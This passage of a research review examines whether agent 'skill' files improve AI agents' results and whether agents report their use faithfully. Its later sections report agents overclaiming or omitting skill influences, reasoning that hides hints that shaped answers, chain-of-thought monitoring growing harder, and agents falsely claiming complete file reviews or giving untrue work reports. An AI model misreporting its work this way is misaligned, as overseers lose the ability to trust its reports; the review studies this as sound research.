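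Cho and Park limit their conclusions to short coding and mathematics problems with a fixed library and search method, and do not claim that long-running agents would show the same losses. They also note that each model chose when to retrieve a skill, so its paired effect covers only the problems it selected and does not measure its general ability to use skills. To separate the causes further, they suggest supplying the ideal skill directly or showing the model only the skills' descriptions.

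The skills were also unlikely to help much on these tasks, because the coding library explained techniques such as binary search and counting items with a hash map, which the models would have seen many times in training. The researchers turned reasoning off, so the same models might use the skill text better in an ordinary harness.

### Cases where the content mattered

The content of a skill made a much larger difference in an experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). The experiment used 30 randomly chosen tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one containing a correct procedural rule and the other an incorrect one. Without skills, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% of the tasks, compared with 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones.

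Because the two versions had the same purpose, the 20-point gap between them is evidence that the content of the rules mattered. If extra text alone had helped, both versions would have helped. The incorrect rules did little damage, perhaps because the agent already failed most of the tasks without them.

The experiment was small. On 30 tasks, the difference between 40% and 20% is six tasks, and Wang and colleagues had no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs. They also tested only one model.

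*ClawShiftBench* (2026) used more runs and found a larger effect. Its 50 tasks depend on an operating rule that the skill supplies. Models from seven families attempted each task three times under each condition, with the skill placed in the prompt. They succeeded 41.3% of the time without a skill, 41.8% with a wrong skill and 98.8% with the right one. The wrong skill had almost no effect, so extra instructions alone cannot explain the gain.

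The researchers designed these tasks to depend on the rule, as a test of the expense skill would if its grader checked for the $50 limit. The result shows that models can use skill text very reliably when they need it, but not how often real tasks depend on it this way.

### Removing one part at a time

Even when a whole skill makes no difference, one part might help while another does harm. A tester can check by deleting sections, but the results are easy to misread if sections overlap. Suppose the expense skill states the $50 limit in step 3 and repeats it in a worked example. Deleting only one would change nothing, because the agent could still read the limit in the other. The tester would have to delete both to see that the limit matters.

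*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested two sections of the skills separately and together. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote one skill each for cleaning data, querying databases, statistical analysis and reporting. Each skill had a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Nine model configurations, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 56 tasks three times under each condition, and Huang took the majority result.

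To control for length, Huang also wrote skills about setting up office supplies, with the same layout and almost exactly the same length as the data-science skills.

| Text before the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Core procedure only | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and examples | 68.5% |
| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Office-supply skill | 66.9% |

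Each of these differences could be due to chance. Reference notes lowered the pass rate by 0.2 points when added to the core procedure and by 1.0 points when added to the procedure with examples. The 0.8-point difference between these effects is called the interaction. A large interaction would mean that the effect of the notes depended on whether the examples were present, but this one is too small to suggest that.

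Although the average was flat, the skills may still have hurt performance on some tasks. On data cleaning, the pass rate fell from 57.1% without a skill to 50.8% with the full skill. Huang suggests that general advice in the skills conflicted with particular tasks. One task said to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value down. The model passed when given only the core procedure, but followed the notes when they were included.

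That example shows that the text can cause an error, but such conflicts probably don't explain most of the decline. The data-cleaning pass rate fell almost as much, to 52.4%, with the office-supply skill, which contained no advice about missing data. Across 126 combinations of task and model, there were eight fewer passes with the full skill than with no skill, and six fewer with the office-supply skill. Most of the decline could therefore come from placing any long text before the task, or from chance.

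The study has other limits. The models answered in a single reply, without tools or a chance to test their work, and always had the whole skill in the prompt. Huang's data can rule out a moderate average effect but not one of 1 to 3 points. The study also didn't include a skill written by an expert. If such a skill had raised the pass rate, it would have shown that useful guidance could improve results on these tasks. Without that evidence, the lack of a benefit could be due to poor skills or unsuitable tasks.

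Removing a section also makes a skill shorter, so the test changes two things at once. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to vary the presentation while keeping the content as constant as possible. The researchers listed the essential content of 88 SkillsBench documents and rewrote each document in four ways, from abstract principles to a detailed checklist. One version adds exactly one worked example. They checked that each rewrite kept the essential content and added nothing unsupported. The versions can still differ in length, order and emphasis.

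### When the text matters

The largest effects occur when the skill supplies something the model doesn't know. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested this with a large skill library. Skills found by keyword search never did better than three irrelevant skills of the same length. Supplying the right skill directly made a decisive difference only on tasks whose conventions the model could not have known without it. This would explain why *ClawShiftBench*'s rules had a large effect and Cho and Park's advice on binary search had little.

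SkillsBench shows a similar pattern across subjects. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have probably had more relevant training. But the subjects' skills and tasks also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than giving different skills to the same model on the same task.

Task difficulty limits how much any text can help. Huang's models passed 97.6% of reporting tasks without a skill, which left almost nothing to improve. In statistical analysis they passed only 29.4%, and instructions may not help a model that cannot do the calculations. Only 17 of the 56 tasks fell between these extremes, with pass rates of 30% to 80%. To allow for different starting points, SkillsBench also reports the normalised gain,

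g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

which is the share of failures that skills eliminated. GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 19.7, but their normalised gains were almost the same, at 38.1% and 37.0%. GPT-5.5 simply had fewer failures left to fix.

An agent can follow a skill closely and still fail if the skill is wrong. One SkillsBench task asks for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. An agent preparing a skill for this task wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion by a factor of 1,000, whereas the hand-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. Both runs that used the agent's own skill gave answers that were wrong by three orders of magnitude. Every other step was correct, so the error came from the skill text. The grader now also accepts the millimetre reading, so both runs would pass today,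 but the skill text would still have determined their answers.

The longest skills helped least in SkillsBench. They raised scores by 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for short skills and 21.5 for medium-length ones. But the 0.7 figure comes from only five tasks, and each length group contains different tasks, so these results don't show that cutting a long skill would help.

For the expense skill, a test on ordinary ledgers could easily miss the effect of the most important sentence, which tells the agent to stop and ask if the totals differ from the bank statement by more than $50. If the totals nearly always match, the rule hardly ever applies, and removing it leaves the success rate unchanged. A better test would run the agent on a ledger with a $60 discrepancy under two versions of the skill, one with a $50 limit and one with a $100 limit. If the agent repeatedly stops to ask under the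 first version and continues under the second, the written limit is controlling its decision.

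## Why do agents succeed without following a skill, and fail while following it?

Whether an agent followed its skill and whether it got the right result are separate questions. For the expense skill, that gives four combinations.

| | Correct report | Wrong report |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the skill** | The agent runs the script, checks the totals against the bank statement, fills in the template and deletes the copy. | The template has no row for software subscriptions, so the agent leaves them out. |
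| **Did not follow it** | The agent never opens the bank statement, but the ledger is complete anyway. | The agent never opens the bank statement and misses a payment that the ledger lacks. |

In the bottom row, the agent takes the same shortcut both times, and the result depends only on the ledger. The agent that left out the subscriptions used the template as instructed, but wrongly treated its rows as a full list of what belongs in the report.

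### Different behaviour, same score

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for skill effects that test scores don't capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 49 software tasks twice, once with a matching skill and once without. With the skill, the share of tests its code passed was 0.34 percentage points higher on average, and it was unchanged on 45 tasks. Yet the traces of the paired attempts differed in 696 places.

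To find these differences, a program sorts the events in each trace into reading, writing, searching, thinking and running commands, then groups them into phases such as implementation and debugging. It lines up the phases of the two traces and, within each phase, matches stretches where the agent gave similar reasons for its actions. It records a divergence if the matched stretches differ in the files they touch, the text they write or the outcome, or if an action appears in only one trace. It then uses fixed rules to check each divergence against the skill's text for five patterns. One divergence can show several patterns or none.

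The rules found 522 instances. The counts below follow from the paper's averages per task.

| Pattern | What the agent does with the skill | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case prompting | Adds a safeguard for a special case that the skill lists | 186 |
| Surface anchoring | Copies text from the skill into a project where it doesn't fit | 184 |
| Concept bleed | Creates files or content that the task didn't call for | 99 |
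| Redundant exploration | Does extra work but reaches much the same result | 42 |
| Procedural scaffolding | Carries out a step from the skill that it otherwise omits | 11 |

Procedural scaffolding is probably what most people expect from a skill, but it accounts for only 2% of the instances.

About 80% of the instances (415) came from 37 tasks on which the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. Scores on those tasks could hardly rise, even when the skill changed behaviour for the better. But those tasks also made up 76% of the set, and they averaged 11.2 instances each, compared with 9.2 for the ten tasks of medium difficulty. So skills changed behaviour roughly as much on easy tasks as on harder ones, and the 80% mostly reflects how many easy tasks there were.

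A more serious weakness is that the agent ran each task only once per condition. Two runs without a skill would also differ, and Zhou and colleagues had no such pairs for comparison, so they can't tell how many of the 696 divergences the skills caused. They describe the results as a contrast between conditions, not a causal estimate. The patterns are somewhat better evidence because most require a match with the skill's text, but nobody checked the rules for identifying them against human judgments. One skill for writing shell scripts produced ten instances of surface anchoring, which the paper classes as harmful. With that skill, the agent copied error-handling code almost word for word, but its score rose from 73% to 91%.

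Only one skill lowered the score, from 100% to 80%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped at the skill's last step, "commit and document", whereas without the skill it kept checking its work. An agent could well fail by treating the last written step as the end of the job. But the agent wrote and ran a test file in both traces, and a single pair of runs can't rule out chance.

### Skills in real software projects

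The 49 tasks came from an early release of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a benchmark by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind SKILL-USE. The current version covers 98 public skills, each paired with a real code repository. For each skill, a language model wrote ten tasks based on what the skill claims to help with. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 ran in Codex, and Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code. Each of these four combinations attempted every task once with the skill and once without. A typed command loaded the skill, so missed triggers can't explain the results.

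Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose by 0.34 points, from 76.6% to 76.9%. That is far below the 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench, which excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The rise matches the figure from Zhou and colleagues only by coincidence, since the models and most of the tasks differ. The skill that seemed to lower Sonnet 4.5's score by 20 points raised scores by an average of 2.9 points here, which is another reason to doubt that it caused the drop.

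The two runs in a pair got the same score 69% of the time. In 1,313 pairs, both runs passed every check, so the agent didn't need the skill. In another 1,398, both failed the same checks, so the skill didn't fix what the agent got wrong.

Han, Zhang and colleagues found that four skills significantly helped, two significantly harmed and 92 had no detectable effect. Testing 98 skills at the 5% level can produce about five significant results by chance, so some of those six are probably false positives. The two largest effects are more convincing because each had the same direction in all four combinations of model and harness. A skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, raised scores by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. In many of the runs that didn't use Viper, agents wrote their own code for loading settings,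 which passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered scores by 17.0 points.

The paper also concludes that a skill's usefulness depends on the model and harness. The skills' effects had a correlation of at most 0.21 between any two model and harness combinations, and with Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. But if most skills have almost no effect, chance would produce the same low correlations and reversals. Repeated runs would show which explanation is right.

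### Crediting the skill for a success

*Demystifying Agent Skills* tried to identify how skills help by giving agents the same experience in different forms. In the raw condition, the agent received nothing from earlier attempts at the task. In the workflow-memory condition, it received cleaned-up records of those attempts, and in the skill condition, a skill that a language model had written from the same records. The main analysis used 528 matched sets of three runs by GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness.

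Agents succeeded in 59.1% of raw runs, 55.9% of runs with workflow memory and 61.9% of runs with a skill. The skill's lead over workflow memory was 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4), so a skill seems to be the better way to package experience. Its lead over raw runs was only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 8.0), so the experiment doesn't establish that having a skill raised the success rate, even though the skills came from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

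An AI judge then compared the three traces in each set and labelled how the skill had worked. The possible labels were that it had

- given the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a checklist (a "procedural anchor"),
- supplied knowledge that the agent lacked,
- warned the agent about a pitfall,
- played no meaningful part, or
- misled the agent.

The judge chose the first label in 65.7% of cases and the second in 4.5%. The paper concludes that skills mostly steady the agent's actions and seldom supply missing facts. This fits some of the changes in how agents failed. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without skills to 0.2% of runs with them. Failures in which the agent inspected its work but didn't run it barely changed, from 12.5% to 11.7%.

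But the judge gave the skill too much credit. It labelled 61.6% of the skill runs as successes guided by the skill and only 0.2% as the agent's own successes. Since 59.1% of raw runs also succeeded, many of those agents would probably have succeeded anyway. The judge even labelled 10.4% of raw runs as guided by a skill, although those agents had none. A person checked that the categories fitted sample traces, but that check didn't cover the 528 comparisons. The judge's labels are better evidence that a trace resembled the skill than that the skill was necessary. Zhou and colleagues probably found so few cases of procedural scaffolding because they counted a step only if the agent had omitted it in the other run.

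Agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of skill runs, which amounts to about a quarter of the skill runs that failed. That category combines two opposite problems, applying a rule too rigidly and disregarding it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the second problem in *SELFEVOSKILL*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the skills for 89 SkillsBench tasks and then examined 25 cases that still failed. In 14 of them, the revised skill contained the relevant guidance but the agent didn't follow it correctly, so better text alone would not have been enough.

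In another experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attempted SkillsBench tasks with between 5 and 100 skills in the store. As the store grew, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while the success rate went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The paper concludes that opening the intended skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. But the drop to 3.3% doesn't show that agents managed without the right skill, because an agent that opened all 100 skills, including the one it needed, would score only 1% on this measure. With 100 skills in the store, agents still opened 54% to 74% of the skills they needed, along with many others.

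### Relevant skills that lead to wrong results

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with a skill but passed the same task without one, or with a similar skill. They used the OpenCode harness and tasks from SkillsBench and *SWE-Skills-Bench*, and added public skills that resembled the originals. After removing unclear and duplicate cases, they sorted the remaining 125 failures by cause.

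| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a required element incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The skill's procedure used up the agent's budget | 4 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked with different software from the grader's | 13 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

The first three causes, all faults in carrying out the task, account for 86 of the failures (69%). Checking that a skill is on the right topic would therefore have prevented very few of them.

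In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. Suppose exports are $300 billion, imports are $350 billion and GDP is $2,000 billion. The agent with the skill used the formula

(exports − imports) / GDP = (300 − 350) / 2,000 = −0.025

whereas the successful run multiplied the result by 100 to get −2.5. The grader expected −2.5 and found the agent's values 100 times too small. The agent had the right economics and the right data, but it expressed the answer in the wrong form. The published example doesn't include the passage of the skill that led to the bare ratio, so the case for blaming the skill rests on the comparison between the two runs.

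The influence of the skill's text is clearer in a task about a program that answers questions from documents. The task required adjustable settings, including how the program divided up the documents, how many passages it retrieved, and which model it used. An example in the skill covered the first two but not the model. The agent made exactly the settings in the example adjustable and left out the model.

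Dong and colleagues attribute many of these failures to agents trusting a relevant skill too much and treating its examples, defaults and templates as requirements. Skill authors make this mistake more likely when they present examples in the same way as instructions. The closer an example is to the task, the easier it is to copy details that don't fit. One task in *SWE-Skills-Bench* asked for four workflow files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill had a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but the template's first line placed the file in `.github/workflows/`. Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in the right folder and passed all 16 checks without the skill, but with the skill it put them under `.github/workflows/` and failed 14.

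The skill may not have caused all 125 failures. The agent passed without any skill in only 38 of these cases. In the other 87, it passed with a different skill, which may simply have been more helpful. For example, if one expense skill lists subscriptions and another doesn't, an agent using the second may leave them out because it would have done so with no skill at all. This doubt applies most to faults in carrying out the task, the largest group of causes. They made up 69 of the 87 failures in comparisons between skills (79%), but only 17 of the 38 in comparisons with no skill (45%).

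The 125 cases also can't show how often skills cause failures, because the researchers searched for pairs in which one run failed and the other passed. Some of those pairs will differ only by chance.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agent may succeed with a skill because the model could already do the task, because a few words in the skill prompted it to think of something useful, because it did extra checking, or because it improvised where the skill was no help. An agent that fails may have followed the text too literally. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a tester changes the expense skill.

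| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior ability | Remove the skill | Agents succeed just as often |
| Priming by a few words | Keep only a mention of the bank statement | Most of the skill's benefit remains |
| Extra checking | Replace the skill with an instruction to check the work | Most of the benefit remains |
| Improvisation | Make the bundled script fail | Agents find another method and still get the right totals |
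| Over-literal execution | Add a row for subscriptions to the template | Subscriptions appear in reports only when the template has the row |

Each test needs repeated runs, and the first four also need tasks that agents sometimes fail.

*SkillAxe* (2026) describes a case in which a brief warning may have made the difference between failure and success. An agent had to fill in a Word template for job offers by replacing placeholders with an employee's details. Word can store a placeholder in several pieces, and the agent searched each piece for the whole placeholder, so it found nothing and the letter stayed blank. An agent with an improved skill, which included a brief warning about this problem, succeeded. To find out whether the rest of the skill mattered, a tester could give the agent only the warning, with a placebo skill as a control.

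*Demystifying Agent Skills* made a similar comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 command-line tasks, running each five times. Agents succeeded in 50.0% of runs with no help, 47.7% with a short plan based on the task's instructions, 59.2% with a template that told them to define success and test for it, and 79.2% with a full skill. A short plan was evidently not enough to produce the skill's benefit. Extra checking may explain some of that benefit, but the 9-point gain from the testing template could be due to chance. The skills also had an unusual advantage, because a model had written each one from five successful attempts at the same task.

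Extra checking had a clearer effect in one case from *SWE-Skills-Bench*. A skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41.3 points. Without the skill, the model installed the necessary software in only four of the ten tasks, and in the others it submitted code without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the software and ran the tests every time. The other three combinations of model and harness installed the software in at least nine of the ten tasks even without the skill, and the skill did not consistently help them. An instruction to install the software and run the tests might have helped GPT-5.4-mini just as much.

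Checking can also be wasteful. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent passed with a skill but used more than twice the time or tokens of another successful run. The most common cause, in 67 cases, was excessive testing and debugging after the main work was done.

An agent can do better by choosing its own method than by using the one a skill recommends. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam-scheduling task that allowed any method, although its skills favoured integer programming, which finds the best solution by exact calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, one of them with an approximate method. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one of those runs, it left out part of the formula it was optimising, corrected this, and then spent the remaining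 time debugging the search.

GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. In one run its solver also stopped working, but GPT-5.5 switched to an approximate method, kept a valid schedule and checked the final files. Under strict compliance scoring, GPT-5.5 would lose points for abandoning the recommended method, while DeepSeek would get credit for persisting with it. Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of 87 tasks, skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. With only three runs per condition, however, chance could account for many of the smaller differences.

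The best evidence that agents fail by following a skill too literally would come from changing a single detail of the skill. Gao and colleagues nearly did this with a task that required an agent to remove identifying details from a research paper while keeping at least 60% of the text. The skill's code rejected any version that kept less than 80%, and a later check set the minimum at 70%, so an agent that followed the skill could discard a valid result. After a revision set both limits to 60%, the task's score rose from 0 to 1. But the revision also reorganised the skill's code, so the new limits may not explain the whole increase.

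## Can an agent's own account show which skill it used?

When asked which skills they used, agents often credit skills that made no difference to their answers, and they can leave out text that did. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with BackTrace, a method that compares an agent's claim with a paired run.

Hu and colleagues had each model solve a problem with a skill's text in its prompt. Once the model's answer was final, they gave it the skill's name in a second request and asked whether it had used the skill. They counted the model as relying on the skill if its answer to the problem differed from the one it gave without the skill.

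The test set, BackroomBench, has 300 logic problems and 283 competition mathematics problems. Each logic problem gives facts and rules about invented categories, such as "every lorpusoid is a shumpusling", and the model must decide whether a conclusion is true or false. The main logic skill, Forward Chaining, tells the model to apply each rule in one direction only. Twelve models attempted the logic problems: Qwen2.5 and a Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1 in three sizes each, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Six of them also attempted the mathematics problems.

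### Comparing claims with effects

Each pair of runs has one of four results. The counts below are for an invented agent that answers 100 questions.

| | Agent says it used the skill | Agent does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes without the skill** | Faithful report: n11 = 15 | Silent uptake: n10 = 15 |
| **Answer stays the same** | Performative use: n01 = 20 | Correct denial: n00 = 50 |

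The skill changed 30 answers, and the agent failed to credit it for half of them. It claimed to have used the skill 35 times, and 20 of those claims (57%) were performative. Hu and colleagues combine the two errors in a fidelity score:

fidelity = 2n11 / (2n11 + n10 + n01) = 30 / (30 + 15 + 20) = 0.46

A score of 1 means that the agent claimed the skill whenever the skill changed the answer, and never otherwise. Lower scores are harder to interpret. If the agent had claimed the skill all 100 times, n11 would be 30 and n01 would be 70, and the score would be 60 / (60 + 0 + 70), which is also 0.46. Those claims would not show when the skill had mattered, whereas the agent's actual claims were at least somewhat more common when it had.

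Most of the real models behaved like the second agent. With the correct logic skill, they said they had used it in 97% to 100% of runs, but it changed from 1% to 56% of their answers. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had the best fidelity score, 0.72, only because the skill changed more of their answers. On mathematics, models said they had used the correct skill in 87% to 100% of runs, but it changed 7% to 20% of their answers.

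Models still claimed to have used the logic skill in 98% to 100% of runs when Hu and colleagues asked for the answer and the claim in a single reply, so asking a separate question did not cause the high rate of claims.

### The procedure matters more than its name

Hu and colleagues also altered the skill to find out which part affected the answers, as other studies have done by corrupting or removing sections. The table shows the change in accuracy on the logic problems, in percentage points, for three of the models. Without a skill, GPT-5.4-mini answered 29% correctly, Qwen2.5-14B 57% and GPT-5-mini 100%.

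| Version of the skill | What the model receives | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Forward Chaining | +52 | +17 | −1 |
| Paraphrase | The same procedure in other words | +56 | +14 | −1 |
| Misleading | The procedure plus a rule that allows reasoning backwards | +50 | +15 | −19 |
| Name swap | The procedure under another skill's name | +50 | +16 | −1 |
| Content swap | Another procedure under the name Forward Chaining | −1 | +1 | 0 |
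| Irrelevant | A skill that does not apply | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The accuracy gains remained when the skill was renamed but disappeared when its procedure was changed, so they came from the skill's content. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen2.5-14B, because the correct skill raised no other model's accuracy by more than 3 points.

The models' claims did not vary with the skill's content in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have used the skill in nearly every run with each of the six versions, whether its accuracy rose by 50 points or not at all.

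The misleading version adds an invalid rule that would let a model conclude from "every dog is an animal" that any animal is a dog. Hu and colleagues built each problem so that reversing one of its rules leads to the wrong answer. Most models did about as well with this version as with the correct one, but GPT-5-mini, which had made no mistakes without a skill, got 19% of the problems wrong with it. The other models may have rejected the added rule as invalid, or may have largely ignored it. GPT-5-mini claimed to have used the skill in nearly every run with either version, so a user could not have told from its account that the misleading version was causing errors.

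### Looking for signs in a single run

A paired run takes extra time and money, so it would be useful if something in an ordinary run showed that the skill had mattered. Hu and colleagues tested four possible signs on 3,600 logic runs. The skill changed the answer in 34% of those runs.

| Sign | Runs with the sign | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it used the skill | 95% | 32% | 90% |
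| Its reasoning contains the phrase "forward chain" | 7% | 37% | 8% |
| Its reasoning resembles the skill's text | 49% | 31% | 45% |
| An AI judge thinks the skill affected the answer | 76% | 31% | 69% |

Precision is the share of runs with the sign in which the skill changed the answer. Picking runs at random would give a precision of 34%, so a sign with a precision of 32% is no better than chance. Recall is the share of changed answers that come from runs with the sign. The agents' claims had a recall of 90%, but picking 95% of runs at random would give a recall of about 95%. The phrase "forward chain" had a precision of 37%, but that figure comes from only about 250 runs, so the 3-point difference from random picking could easily be chance.

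The agents rarely named the procedure in their reasoning but nearly always claimed to have used it when asked. The request included the skill's name, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

### Teams name skills that nobody gave them

Hu and colleagues also gave the problems to teams of agents. On logic problems, one agent collected the facts, a second applied the rules, a third checked the work and a fourth gave the final answer. The team then had to name the skills it had used, the agent that supplied each one and the most influential agent.

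When no member had a skill, eleven of the twelve teams still named a skill or a source in at least 95% of logic runs. The twelfth, the team using the smallest DeepSeek model, did so in 59%. On mathematics, five of the six teams did so in at least 99% of runs and the other in 77%.

This is probably due in part to the question, which asked for skills and their suppliers. The scoring also counted ordinary descriptions. In one run where a member had Forward Chaining, the Qwen2.5-14B team named the right member but listed the skills as "logical reasoning" and "derivation". A team with no skill file could give the same answer and mean only that it had reasoned logically. Still, a reader cannot tell from such an answer whether any skill file was involved.

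Teams also lost track of skills that had affected their answers. Removing the skill from the Qwen2.5-14B team changed 33% of its answers, but the team correctly named both the skill and its source in only 1% of runs. GPT-5-mini's team named both correctly in 71% of runs, although removing the skill changed only 1% of its answers.

The teams' choices of their most influential member were no more reliable. Depending on the model, these choices did not match the results of tests that removed one member at a time in 2% to 99% of runs. The tests identified one top contributor per team, so a team that always named the same member would score near either extreme by luck.

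### What an unchanged answer can hide

"Performative use" is too harsh a name for some of these claims. A person who adds up a bill with a calculator has used the calculator, even if mental arithmetic would have given the same total. Likewise, an agent may follow the expense skill's instruction to check the bank statement, find that the totals match, and produce the same report it would have produced without the skill. Its claim to have used the skill would be true, but would count as performative under Hu and colleagues' test.

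The problem is worst when models already answer every question correctly without the skill. On 200 easier logic problems, eight of the models had perfect scores with and without the skill. Their answers could not change without becoming wrong, so every claim to have used the skill counted as performative. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can alter a model's reasoning without altering its answer.

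A changed answer is also weak evidence that the skill's content mattered. Excluding the two GPT-5.4 models, the average share of answers changed was 24% with the correct logic skill and 26% with the irrelevant one. Qwen2.5-7B was close to guessing, with 48% accuracy without a skill. The irrelevant skill changed 44% of its answers but lowered its accuracy by only 2 points. Almost any added text might have had a similar effect, but Hu and colleagues had no placebo or repeated no-skill runs to measure this.

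Qwen2.5-14B changed 29% of its answers with the correct skill and 31% with the irrelevant one. It reported using the correct skill in practically every run and the irrelevant one in none. By Hu and colleagues' definition, every answer that changed with the irrelevant skill was therefore a case of silent uptake. But the model's output may have been a reasonable report that it had not followed a procedure that didn't apply.

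It also makes the search for signs in a single run harder than it should be, because the agent's reasoning could not reveal a change that arbitrary text would have caused. The evidence against self-reports is strongest for the GPT-5.4 models. The correct skill clearly helped them and the irrelevant one did not, yet they reported using each in at least 95% of runs.

The study also leaves out much of what agents normally do with skills. The problems were short, the skill was always in the prompt, and the model had no files to open or scripts to run. Many of the models were small or old even when the study appeared in July 2026.

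### Newer models and written reasoning

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran a similar removal test on newer models, with user suggestions instead of skills. (They are not the team behind *Counterfactual Trace Auditing*.) They asked eleven leading models 1,708 general-knowledge questions, each with a suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming any information their answer depended on. To reduce the effect of chance, they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four attempts without it.

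Nine of the eleven models credited the suggestions that had influenced them in only 1% to 31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that had influenced it but also 65% of those that had not, so it overclaimed, as it had with skills.

Newer models are therefore not necessarily better at this, but they usually erred by leaving out an influence, whereas the models Hu and colleagues tested mostly credited things that had not influenced them. The source of the information may explain some of the difference. Qwen3-8B, an older open model, never credited a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. When the same kind of information came from a tool, the model credited it in 94% of the cases where it had changed the answer and 49% of the cases where it had not. Agents usually load skills through a tool, so they may be more likely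 to overclaim skills than to leave them out. Nobody has run this test on the newest models with skills.

Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on examples labelled by the removal test. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions credited and the share of other suggestions left uncredited. Guessing would score 0.50. Training raised the scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. But when they trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. A model trained this way would probably need examples with skills before anyone could rely on its reports about them.

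A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what influenced its answer. In several earlier studies, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), models' reasoning omitted hints that had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would disclose an influence that did appear in their reasoning. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning that told the model, for example, to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. Three open models normally included the expected name more than 99% of the time, but only 7% to 44% of the time with the insertion. When asked why the name was missing, the models often gave an unrelated reason. They disclosed a reasonable-sounding instruction in 14% to 71% of cases and an outrageous one in 1% to 18%.

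So a model's reasoning can determine its answer even when its later explanation omits that reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch things a final report leaves out, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that such monitoring will become harder as models grow more capable.

### What a trace of tool calls can show

A trace is better evidence of an agent's actions than the agent's own account, because the harness, not the agent, records the tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared traces with agents' final reports in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports referred to only about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave most actions out, so this is not a sign of dishonesty, but it means that an agent may have taken an action that its report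 doesn't mention.

The reports also resembled the agent's stated plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. A skill is not the agent's own plan, but the same thing could happen with a skill. An agent that skipped the deletion step in the expense procedure might still include that step in its report.

A trace can disprove an agent's claims about what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context. They counted a file as opened if a line found only in that file appeared in a tool result. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading because the agent claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of 100 runs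 and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of those 53.

Agents' accounts of everyday work often contain errors too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the conversation and tool records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

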